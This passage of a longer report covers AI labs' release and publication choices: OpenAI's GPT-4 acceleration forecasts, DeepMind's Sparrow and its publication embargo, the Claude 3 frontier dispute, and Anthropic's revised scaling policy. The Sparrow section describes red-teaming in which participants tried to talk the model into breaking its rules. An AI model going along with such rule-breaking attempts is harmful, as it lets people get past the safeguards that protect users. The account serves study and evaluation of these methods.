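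A footnote also quotes OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI did not suggest that anyone had reached that point.

To study acceleration risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters and asked them how changing the timing of GPT-4's launch, its publicity, or the way OpenAI sold access would affect concrete indicators of that risk. It chose the forecasters for their track records in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of AI, and cited *Superforecasting*, a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner about people who do well in such contests.

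The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two of them: delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI did not wait the further six months, which would have moved the launch to September 2023, and it did not explain why in that section. Elsewhere in the card, it described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. These are reasonable considerations, but the list does not show how much weight OpenAI gave to acceleration. A small predicted benefit might not have justified keeping a useful product from customers for half a year, but a large one would make the decision much harder to defend for a company that claimed to be worried about acceleration.

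OpenAI published nothing that would settle this. The section does not give the number of forecasters, the indicators, the probabilities, the size of the predicted effects or the date of the predictions. The date matters because a forecast made before ChatGPT's launch would have been about a calmer industry, in which a six-month delay might have had more effect.

OpenAI did write that "recent deployments" had shown that quiet publicity can have limited effect, particularly for capabilities that are new and accessible. It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview with hardly any publicity, and users spread the word themselves, which a lab can do little to control.

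OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by raising demand for competing products in other countries. This matches what was already happening with ChatGPT, which had prompted Chinese companies to build rivals before they could have learned much about how it worked. OpenAI listed other factors that could speed up a race, such as government innovation policies and the unwritten know-how that scientists share.

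OpenAI called its approach experimental and said it was working on better estimates. But the section is better evidence of concern about acceleration than Anthropic's brief remark about Claude, published the same month, because OpenAI defined the risk, paid for an outside prediction and reported a result unfavorable to its decision. It is weak evidence that the concern had much effect on what OpenAI did, because OpenAI had many other reasons to spend those months on GPT-4 and launched ChatGPT in the middle of them.

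### What OpenAI left out of the technical report

The GPT-4 technical report is about 100 pages long, including the system card, but it contains less information about how OpenAI built GPT-4 than the GPT-2 paper did about GPT-2, a much smaller model.

| | What OpenAI disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A Transformer, the standard design for language models | The size and all further details |
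| Data | Public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies | The sources, and how OpenAI selected and combined them |
| Computing | That small training runs predicted the result of the full one | The hardware and the amount of computing power |
| Feedback training | RLHF and the rule-based reward models, with full rubrics | The human comparisons and most settings |

OpenAI said it withheld technical details of GPT-4 because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say whether the safety implications it meant were misuse, acceleration or both. It had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over misuse alone, so openly citing competition was new. The week GPT-4 was released, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, though he expected safety to become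 more important.

The pattern in the table fits his answer. OpenAI sold the product without publishing how it was made, as a company protecting a commercial lead would. It disclosed the most about its methods for making GPT-4 refuse harmful requests, which rivals could adopt without catching up on pretraining. Anthropic had divided its disclosures in much the same way.

OpenAI also published one result that may have encouraged competitors. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, its average error at predicting the next piece of text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the formula

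$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is computing power, $a$ and $c$ are positive constants and $b$ is negative. The constant $c$ is the error that no amount of computing can remove. If $b$ were −0.05, for example, a run with 10,000 times more computing power would cut the rest of the error to 63% of its earlier value. OpenAI left out its constants and measured computing power only relative to GPT-4, so a rival could not use the curve directly. But the rival did learn that such forecasts still worked at GPT-4's scale, and that a company could therefore spend a very large sum on training with some confidence about the outcome. It also learned that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

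One objection to the secrecy is that it made outside safety research harder. In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, Hao complained to IBM's Sascha Brodsky, "There is no visibility into their datasets anymore". A researcher who finds a bias or a dangerous skill in a model needs the training data to trace its source. Researchers also need the data to check test results. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it dropped those tests from its results. Only OpenAI could run that check, so everyone else had to trust that it had found all such cases.

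The objection is weaker for the other items. Somebody trying to provoke GPT-4 into harmful answers needs access to the model and gains little from knowing what hardware trained it. ARC's main complaint may also have been about access, since it lacked the final version and the ability to train it further. OpenAI could have granted both without publishing anything. OpenAI promised to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. It also released its software for evaluating models so that outsiders could run their own tests through the interface.

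OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, but ten days after the launch the news site Semafor reported that the model had a trillion parameters. OpenAI did not confirm the figure, though even an unconfirmed number would have helped a competitor decide how large a model to train.

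## DeepMind's unreleased Sparrow and its later limits on publication

DeepMind had a feedback-trained chatbot, Sparrow, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and, unlike Anthropic with Claude, disclosed it publicly. In September 2022 the London lab, which Google had bought in 2014, published a detailed paper on Sparrow but did not open the model to the public. By 2025 Google's chatbots were on general release, but DeepMind was reportedly holding back some of its papers for six months.

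### How DeepMind built Sparrow

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and a handwritten prompt containing an example of a good conversation. They added two things to ordinary RLHF. Sparrow could search Google and show the passage it had relied on, so the people judging an answer could check it. The researchers also broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules, such as not making threats, not claiming to have feelings and not offering financial advice.

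Paid participants did two main tasks. In one, they read part of a conversation and picked the best of several continuations. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to talk the model into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. This second task produced 14,576 conversations. Participants agreed with each other more when they judged specific rules than when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general. Their agreement scores were 0.53 and 0.37 respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

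DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement. One scored how much people would like an answer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Reinforcement learning used both. Sparrow used them again when talking to people: it drafted eight answers, four with search results and four without, and showed the one with the highest value of

$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+e^{\bar p}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

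Here $p$ is the answer's preference score, $\bar p$ is the average preference score, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule $i$ of the $n$ rules.

Under this formula, an answer could make up for breaking a rule by being slightly more popular. Suppose an answer of average popularity has a 95% chance of following each of 23 rules. Its $R$ is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. A second answer is the same except that it almost certainly breaks one rule, with a $q$ of 0.05. That lowers the second factor only to about 0.84. The second answer would still have the higher $R$ if its preference score were 0.3 points above average, which means that about 57% of people would prefer it to the first.

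### What Sparrow could and could not do

In a test of 18 of Sparrow's 23 rules, participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. They succeeded about three times as often against the original model, according to Google DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the blog post that announced Sparrow.

DeepMind's other headline figure overstates how often Sparrow gave a supported answer. Participants judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by the passage shown. The blog post gives this as the success rate on factual questions in general. But Sparrow offered evidence in only 84% of the cases where participants thought it was needed, so it gave a supported answer in about two-thirds of them.

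An answer supported by its source can still be wrong, because the source may be wrong. Some of the researchers therefore checked the facts in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the original model, which could not search. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, compared with 63% of the original model's.

Training did not make Sparrow better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on some of these rules to spare participants distress, and Sparrow could often find a web page that backed up a bad answer.

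Feedback training also made the model more biased. One test consists of ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, where the correct answer is "I don't know". Sparrow's average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have occurred because Sparrow less often declined to answer.

### Why DeepMind kept the model private

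DeepMind called Sparrow a "research model and proof of concept". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who helped supervise the project, told VentureBeat that the lab had not deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about possible business uses, he said DeepMind was "not close to there", an assessment the test results support.

Neither Irving nor the blog post gave acceleration as a reason. Glaese and colleagues warned about misuse, saying that others could use their methods to enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, but they still published the methods. The paper contains the prompts, examples of the rules, the design of both reward models and many of the training settings. DeepMind also released sample conversations with the researchers' ratings.

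Google had been similarly cautious about an earlier chatbot of its own. A spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

Comparing Sparrow with ChatGPT gives a rough test of whether publishing a paper can set off a race the way releasing a product can. Both were feedback-trained chatbots, and Sparrow could cite its sources, which ChatGPT could not do at launch. A well-equipped competitor could have learned a good deal from the Sparrow paper, and OpenAI used a similar idea a few months later in GPT-4's rule-based reward models. Yet it was ChatGPT, a free product, that led Google to declare a "code red". The comparison is imperfect because outsiders could not try Sparrow, and ChatGPT may have been better. Still, it suggests that DeepMind did little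 to encourage racing by publishing the paper and withholding the product, though avoiding a race was not its stated aim.

### Hassabis on caution and "freeloaders"

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, discussed Sparrow in an interview TIME published in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. He urged competitors to be more careful and said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a test with a limited group of users, sometime in 2023.

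DeepMind waited because it wanted to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said. Sparrow had already been citing sources in September, so perhaps DeepMind wanted it to do so more reliably. Hassabis's reason concerned the quality of the product, and would have applied just as well if DeepMind had had no competitors.

Hassabis came much closer to expressing concern about acceleration when he talked about Chinchilla. DeepMind's early 2022 paper on the model showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. He told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use it to release more powerful systems without safeguards.

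DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper partly because "we weren't the only people to know". Christiano later made much the same argument in defense of RLHF, and a lab could make it about most discoveries. If DeepMind had wanted above all to avoid speeding up the field, it would have been more reluctant to publish Chinchilla than to release Sparrow. Any lab with enough computing power could use the Chinchilla result to train better models, whereas Sparrow was a flawed chatbot built on one such model.

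Hassabis also suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings. He complained of "freeloaders" who read the research without contributing any, and said they included nation states, which he declined to name. His complaint was not specific to safety. He may have feared what those states would do with the research, or he may just have wanted to stop helping competitors.

### What changed after ChatGPT

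Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had already told his staff in February 2023 to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had run his department like a university, and it had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019. The Post attributed the change to ChatGPT.

Google DeepMind (2023) dates the first launch of Google's chatbot Bard to the same month, although the general public could not use it until March. Google therefore began releasing chatbots and restricting papers at almost the same time.

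DeepMind seems to have let its plan to test Sparrow lapse that spring. In February Hassabis said DeepMind was working on a competitor to ChatGPT (Fulterer, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, 2023). At the start of March, Axios still expected a wider release of Sparrow that year (*AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, 2023). In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind, which later built the Gemini models. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a Sparrow beta after that. The most likely explanation is that Google had no use for a second chatbot once it had Bard, but the company doesn't seem to have given a reason.

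### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before publishing, and certain papers were embargoed for six months, according to Investing.com's summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the embargo applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

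The scientists said the aim was to protect Google's competitive edge. Three of them, who had left DeepMind, told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or show that Gemini was weaker than rival models such as GPT-4. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research ecosystem. In the published summaries of this reply, DeepMind neither denied the embargo nor justified it on safety grounds.

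The reported rules themselves also look commercial. A fixed waiting period would do little for a lab worried about misuse, because a dangerous technique is usually still dangerous six months later, whereas a technical lead loses much of its value in that time. A lab worried about acceleration might welcome the delay, but it would have no particular reason to hide Gemini's weaknesses. Keeping them quiet mainly benefits the company selling Gemini, since publishing them does little to help a rival build a better model and helps outside researchers and customers understand the model they are using.

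The later policy nearly reversed the earlier one. In 2022 DeepMind published its research on Sparrow but withheld the product because it thought the product might harm or mislead users. After 2023 Google sold its AI products and delayed publishing some of the research, reportedly to stay ahead of competitors. If slowing the field was ever the goal, the 2022 policy probably served it better, since product launches seem to do more than papers to set off a race.

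Some outsiders thought the new rules would slow progress anyway. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that they marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily. A general restriction can hold back work like AlphaFold, which has been useful to biologists and has little to do with the race to build better chatbots. However, the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI, so it might not have covered AlphaFold.

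### Developments in 2026

Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported Hassabis's view that shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open research were both slowing AI progress. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Hassabis said, because people had a lot to work out before artificial general intelligence arrived. But he said companies were sharing less because of commercial pressure, a result he called "a shame" but understandable. He seems to regard slower progress as a welcome side effect of secrecy, not the reason for it.

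Limits on publication may do little to keep research from rivals. Albergotti wrote that people at leading labs usually tell him secrecy makes no difference, because staff change employers so often that the research might as well be public. Nolan's figures, from the data company Zeki, give this some support. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A six-month embargo does not prevent researchers who move from bringing know-how that never appears in papers.

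The publication rules may have encouraged people to leave, but they were probably a minor cause at most. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had coincided with the tighter rules, which may have made the lab less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. But the current and former employees whom Nolan interviewed attributed the recent departures to other things, including rivals' pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

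It is also unclear how much the secrecy helped Google commercially. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, after the rules were in place, but by August 2026 Google had fallen behind again, according to Fortune (2026). That month, Nolan reported, Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis and the lab's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had both advised on the Sparrow paper.

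In November 2026 a separate dispute broke out over what DeepMind's staff may say in public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in the London office over legally binding limits on speech. The contested clauses ban criticism of the company for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts, but researchers wanted it to change the old contracts too.

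These clauses could make DeepMind's publication policy harder to examine, though they don't determine which papers it publishes. The public knows about the embargo because current and former scientists talked to a newspaper, and people bound by such a contract have good reason not to talk.

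## Claude 3 and the dispute over staying behind the frontier

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised the largest version, Opus, as better than its rivals on most standard tests. This angered some people in AI safety, who believed the company had promised never to lead the field with a public release. Anthropic had published no such promise, but in February 2026 it withdrew its published promise to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

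### What Anthropic said, and to whom

Anthropic's public statements came close to promising that it would stay behind the frontier, but they did not promise it. In *Core views on AI safety*, the company had said it did not wish to speed up AI progress, but it set no limit on how capable the Claude models it released could be.

Amodei went a little further in interviews. In 2022 he said on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build models "way bigger" than other organisations' or stir up excitement about the latest advances. It should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because "we didn't cause the big acceleration that happened late last year". He thought Google's reaction might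 have mattered ten times more than anything else. He added that Anthropic did a lot to stay on the frontier once the industry had changed. Amodei did not state a policy of staying slightly behind, though listeners could easily infer one from these remarks.

The stronger version comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to a comment on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post about Claude 3. Moskovitz's own statement is no longer online and is known only through people who quoted it. Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which also invested early in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression.

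The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the most detailed account. He spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier and use them for safety research, but would release only its second-best models and let someone else raise the public standard first. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy. Anthropic was keeping a Claude model from the public at the time of the conversation, and if Gwern remembered correctly, Amodei was talking about avoiding a race a month before ChatGPT came out. Because Gwern described the conversation publicly only in 2024, it is modest support for Anthropic's account of its motives.

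Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, remembered things differently. He had talked regularly to senior staff before joining and never heard anyone mention such a commitment. He had heard them say they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, but he took these as general thoughts about strategy. A critic replied that another employee had called the idea widespread in 2022. After seeing the employee's words, Hubinger thought the critic had misdescribed them.

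Anthropic gave potential investors a quite different impression in a fundraising document that leaked in 2023, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This does not strictly contradict what Moskovitz and Gwern heard, because a company can train the best model and sell a weaker one. Gwern suggested that holding improvements in reserve might even discourage new competitors, who would know that Anthropic could respond with a better model. Still, if Anthropic had privately ruled out ever launching the best product, it would have been leaving out something its investors would want to know.

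### How far ahead Claude 3 was

In the launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Anthropic wrote that Opus "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". OpenAI had updated GPT-4 since launching it a year earlier, so how Opus compared with it depended on the version. Opus was well ahead of the original on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only slightly ahead on most other tests. It did worse than the November 2023 version. Google had also published scores for its largest Gemini model before Claude 3 appeared.

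Defenders of the launch concluded that Anthropic had barely moved the frontier, if at all. They thought matching a rival's year-old model was consistent with staying behind, particularly since OpenAI presumably had something better in development. Some critics later came to think that Opus had been a real advance.

Anthropic does not seem to have shared its defenders' modest view of Claude 3. A LessWrong user who asked the company reported that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond the state of the art at launch. Anthropic also kept advertising Claude 3 as the most intelligent model on the market.

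### Broken promise or misunderstanding

Critics argued that Anthropic had misled people, either by falsely advertising Claude 3 as better than its rivals or by releasing a better model after leading supporters to believe it would not. One critic thought the advertising mattered even if the lead was small, because outsiders can enforce a commitment like this only if they object as soon as a company claims to have broken it.

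The main reply was that Anthropic had never committed to staying behind the frontier. Even *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that criticised Anthropic for not clarifying its position, acknowledged that this was "not a hard public commitment". One commenter on LessWrong thought nobody should have believed Anthropic would stay behind, since no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep such a promise for long. Another answered that such a promise had seemed more plausible before ChatGPT, when far less money was at stake.

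Anthropic's staff might have spread the idea knowing it was false, noticed the belief and left it uncorrected, or never realised how many people held it. Hubinger favoured an honest misunderstanding that grew as people repeated it. But Moskovitz and Gwern both based their accounts on talking to Amodei himself, so repetition by third parties can't explain what either of them believed. Amodei probably described an intention he held at the time, and they took it for a rule. He may also have meant it as a rule and changed his mind after ChatGPT. The surviving evidence does not show which happened.

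Anthropic's failure to correct the impression that it would not race is easier to criticise. That impression helped the company attract safety-minded engineers and donors, and one public sentence could have ended the confusion.

A former employee has since described the shift as real. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh worked on reinforcement learning and research infrastructure at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, so he saw the last stage himself but must have learned about the earlier ones from others.

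### Whether the release did harm

Many people thought Anthropic had not sped up the AI race, even if it had broken a promise. In a LessWrong poll, most respondents did not think that deploying Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. Those who worried about harm thought it could happen in several ways.

The first was pressure on rivals. If Claude 3 led OpenAI to bring its next model forward by three months, OpenAI would have to save that time on pretraining, feedback training, safety testing or product development. It would be reluctant to cut the first two because it would need the new model to beat Claude 3, so safety testing would be an obvious place to save time. Rushed testing probably mattered little in 2024, when few people expected the next model to cause a catastrophe, but it could become a habit that continued with later models that might. OpenAI could also give capabilities research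 new staff and computers that might otherwise have gone to safety. A narrow lead over an old model was a fairly weak reason to do any of this. The people debating the launch were guessing about its effect, since only OpenAI's staff knew whether it changed their plans.

Revenue is a more certain mechanism, because it works however competitors react. A better product earns more money, which Anthropic can spend on training a stronger one. Supporters expected some of the money to pay for safety research as well. By October 2026, the scale of the spending had itself drawn criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that included deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house team designing chips. Amodei called these ordinary business. They can't be traced to Claude 3 alone, but a lab that always launched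 the second-best model would have found them harder to finance.

People disagree about whether the launch of Claude 3 increased or reduced investment. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that it may have reduced the money going to the leader. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and investors would give it, say, $30 billion. With three comparable companies, investors could not tell which would win, competition would hold down profits, and each company might get $10 billion.

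This argument works only if total investment stays fixed. If investors see a second and third success and decide the field is worth $90 billion, OpenAI still gets its $30 billion and the field has three times as much to spend. Without Anthropic, some of its money would probably have gone to other start-ups or Google's laboratories rather than to OpenAI. One commenter also pointed out that competition usually makes products better. The argument is a stronger case against a monopoly than for the claim that more competitors slow progress.

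More competitors also make it harder to agree on a pause. The post responded that no such agreement was in prospect and that any pause would come from governments. That was reasonable in 2024, but a lab that hopes for a later agreement still has some reason to keep the number of competitors small.

Anthropic stresses the benefit of influence. Its "race to the top" theory is that competitors and lawmakers copy a successful company's safety practices. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". There is some evidence of such copying. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and such policies helped to shape laws in California, New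 York and the European Union.

That example supports staying near the frontier better than it supports leading it. When Anthropic published its policy, its best public model was Claude 2, which Gwern considered substantially weaker than GPT-4. Rivals began copying the policy anyway. Lawmakers may respond differently, since they have more reason to listen to a company with a large business. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a mostly critical essay, the LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) accepted that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

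Advocates of a pause wanted to know what Anthropic would do with the influence it gained by staying competitive. *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists steps the company could take while still competing, such as calling on governments to enforce a worldwide pause, seeking an agreement with other labs to slow down and warning politicians about the automation of office work. Whether Anthropic uses its influence in such ways is a fair test of the argument that this influence justifies staying competitive.

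### The promise that Anthropic did publish

By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic's staff were pointing to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's real commitment on how fast to go. The policy was about danger and did not depend on who was in the lead. It set out capability thresholds, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Under the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. (GovAI is a research institute that studies AI policy.)

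A company following this rule could launch the best model in the world if its safeguards were good enough, but it could not use a competitor's dangerous model to justify releasing one of its own. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, and said the reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom."

Anthropic first had to apply the stricter third level in May 2025. Its evaluators had found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME article described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The company switched on the safeguards, including programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

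That month Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for this level, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people trying to make weapons were more likely to get around the safeguards with clever prompts than to steal the model. This is plausible, but requirements don't constrain a company very firmly if it can rewrite them just as it has to meet them.

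Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

### Version 3 of the scaling policy

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding set of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

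Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on every developer, and if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

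In its announcement, Anthropic gave more practical reasons too. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it was hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer offered reassurance, but passing them did not prove that the models were dangerous. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to put some of the highest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit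 of the policy.

The new policy keeps some commitments to delay, all of which depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
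| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Reducing risk at least as much as those competitors | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Under the first row, Anthropic would hold back only while it was ahead, which closely resembles its reasoning for delaying Claude in 2022. No row covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay, although its founders feared this kind of race and it would have made the old promise hardest to keep. The evidence required in the first two rows may also be hard to get, since labs hide their unreleased models from one another. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information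 to tell which situation applies.

"Highly capable" sets a high bar. In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The test of a dramatic speed-up is a doubling of the rate of progress. Because progress multiplies, two years' worth in one year means squaring the annual gain. If developers normally use three times more computing power each year and use it three times more efficiently, the gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it would be

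$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

times in a single year. Until a model reaches this level, neither of the commitments to delay in the table applies.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It now has to publish safety goals, grade its own progress and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. It released the first report with the policy. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must describe how it compares with those competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must then approve the report. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected the argument that a rival's dangerous model could help to excuse its own, but the policy now allows it to use that argument under supervision.

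### Reactions to the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which excerpts the TIME report.

Chris Painter, director of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, liked the emphasis on published risk reports and safety goals that outsiders could check. But he warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. With a fixed threshold, a company has to stop and explain itself when a model reaches it. Without one, each new model may look only a little riskier than the last, and the company can find a reason to continue every time.

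Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests and showing that it was "open for business". Engadget connected the announcement to the pressure the Pentagon was putting on Anthropic at the time. The timing is suggestive, but the dropped commitment governed when Anthropic could train and release models, which was not at issue in the argument over the government's military use of Claude. Anthropic's published reasons had also been building up for two years.

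Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Anthropic's supporters had made much the same defence over Claude 3, but it is stronger here because the warning was in the policy's text. However, Anthropic had also called the policy a public commitment, and a commitment that lapses when competitors do not match it offers little protection against a race.

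Anthropic's argument depends on how rivals would respond if it paused alone. If they would carry on at the same speed, a pause would remove a careful developer and gain nothing. If they are moving fast partly to keep up with Anthropic, a pause would slow them too, and the case for dropping the promise is weaker. The argument also becomes less convincing as Anthropic gets closer to the frontier, because it is then helping to set the pace rather than following one set by others.

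By autumn 2026, critics were making this point directly. Calvin's list included the abandoned commitment and a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", nearly the opposite of what Gwern had understood in 2022. Amodei conceded the company could have handled the remark better but defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. CA23 thought the company planned to race to the most capable AI it could control and then spend its lead on safety research, but expected that lead to last less than a month. Such a short lead would leave little room for the delay promised in the first row of the table.

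In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in the policy that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

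## Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and calls for joint restraint in 2026

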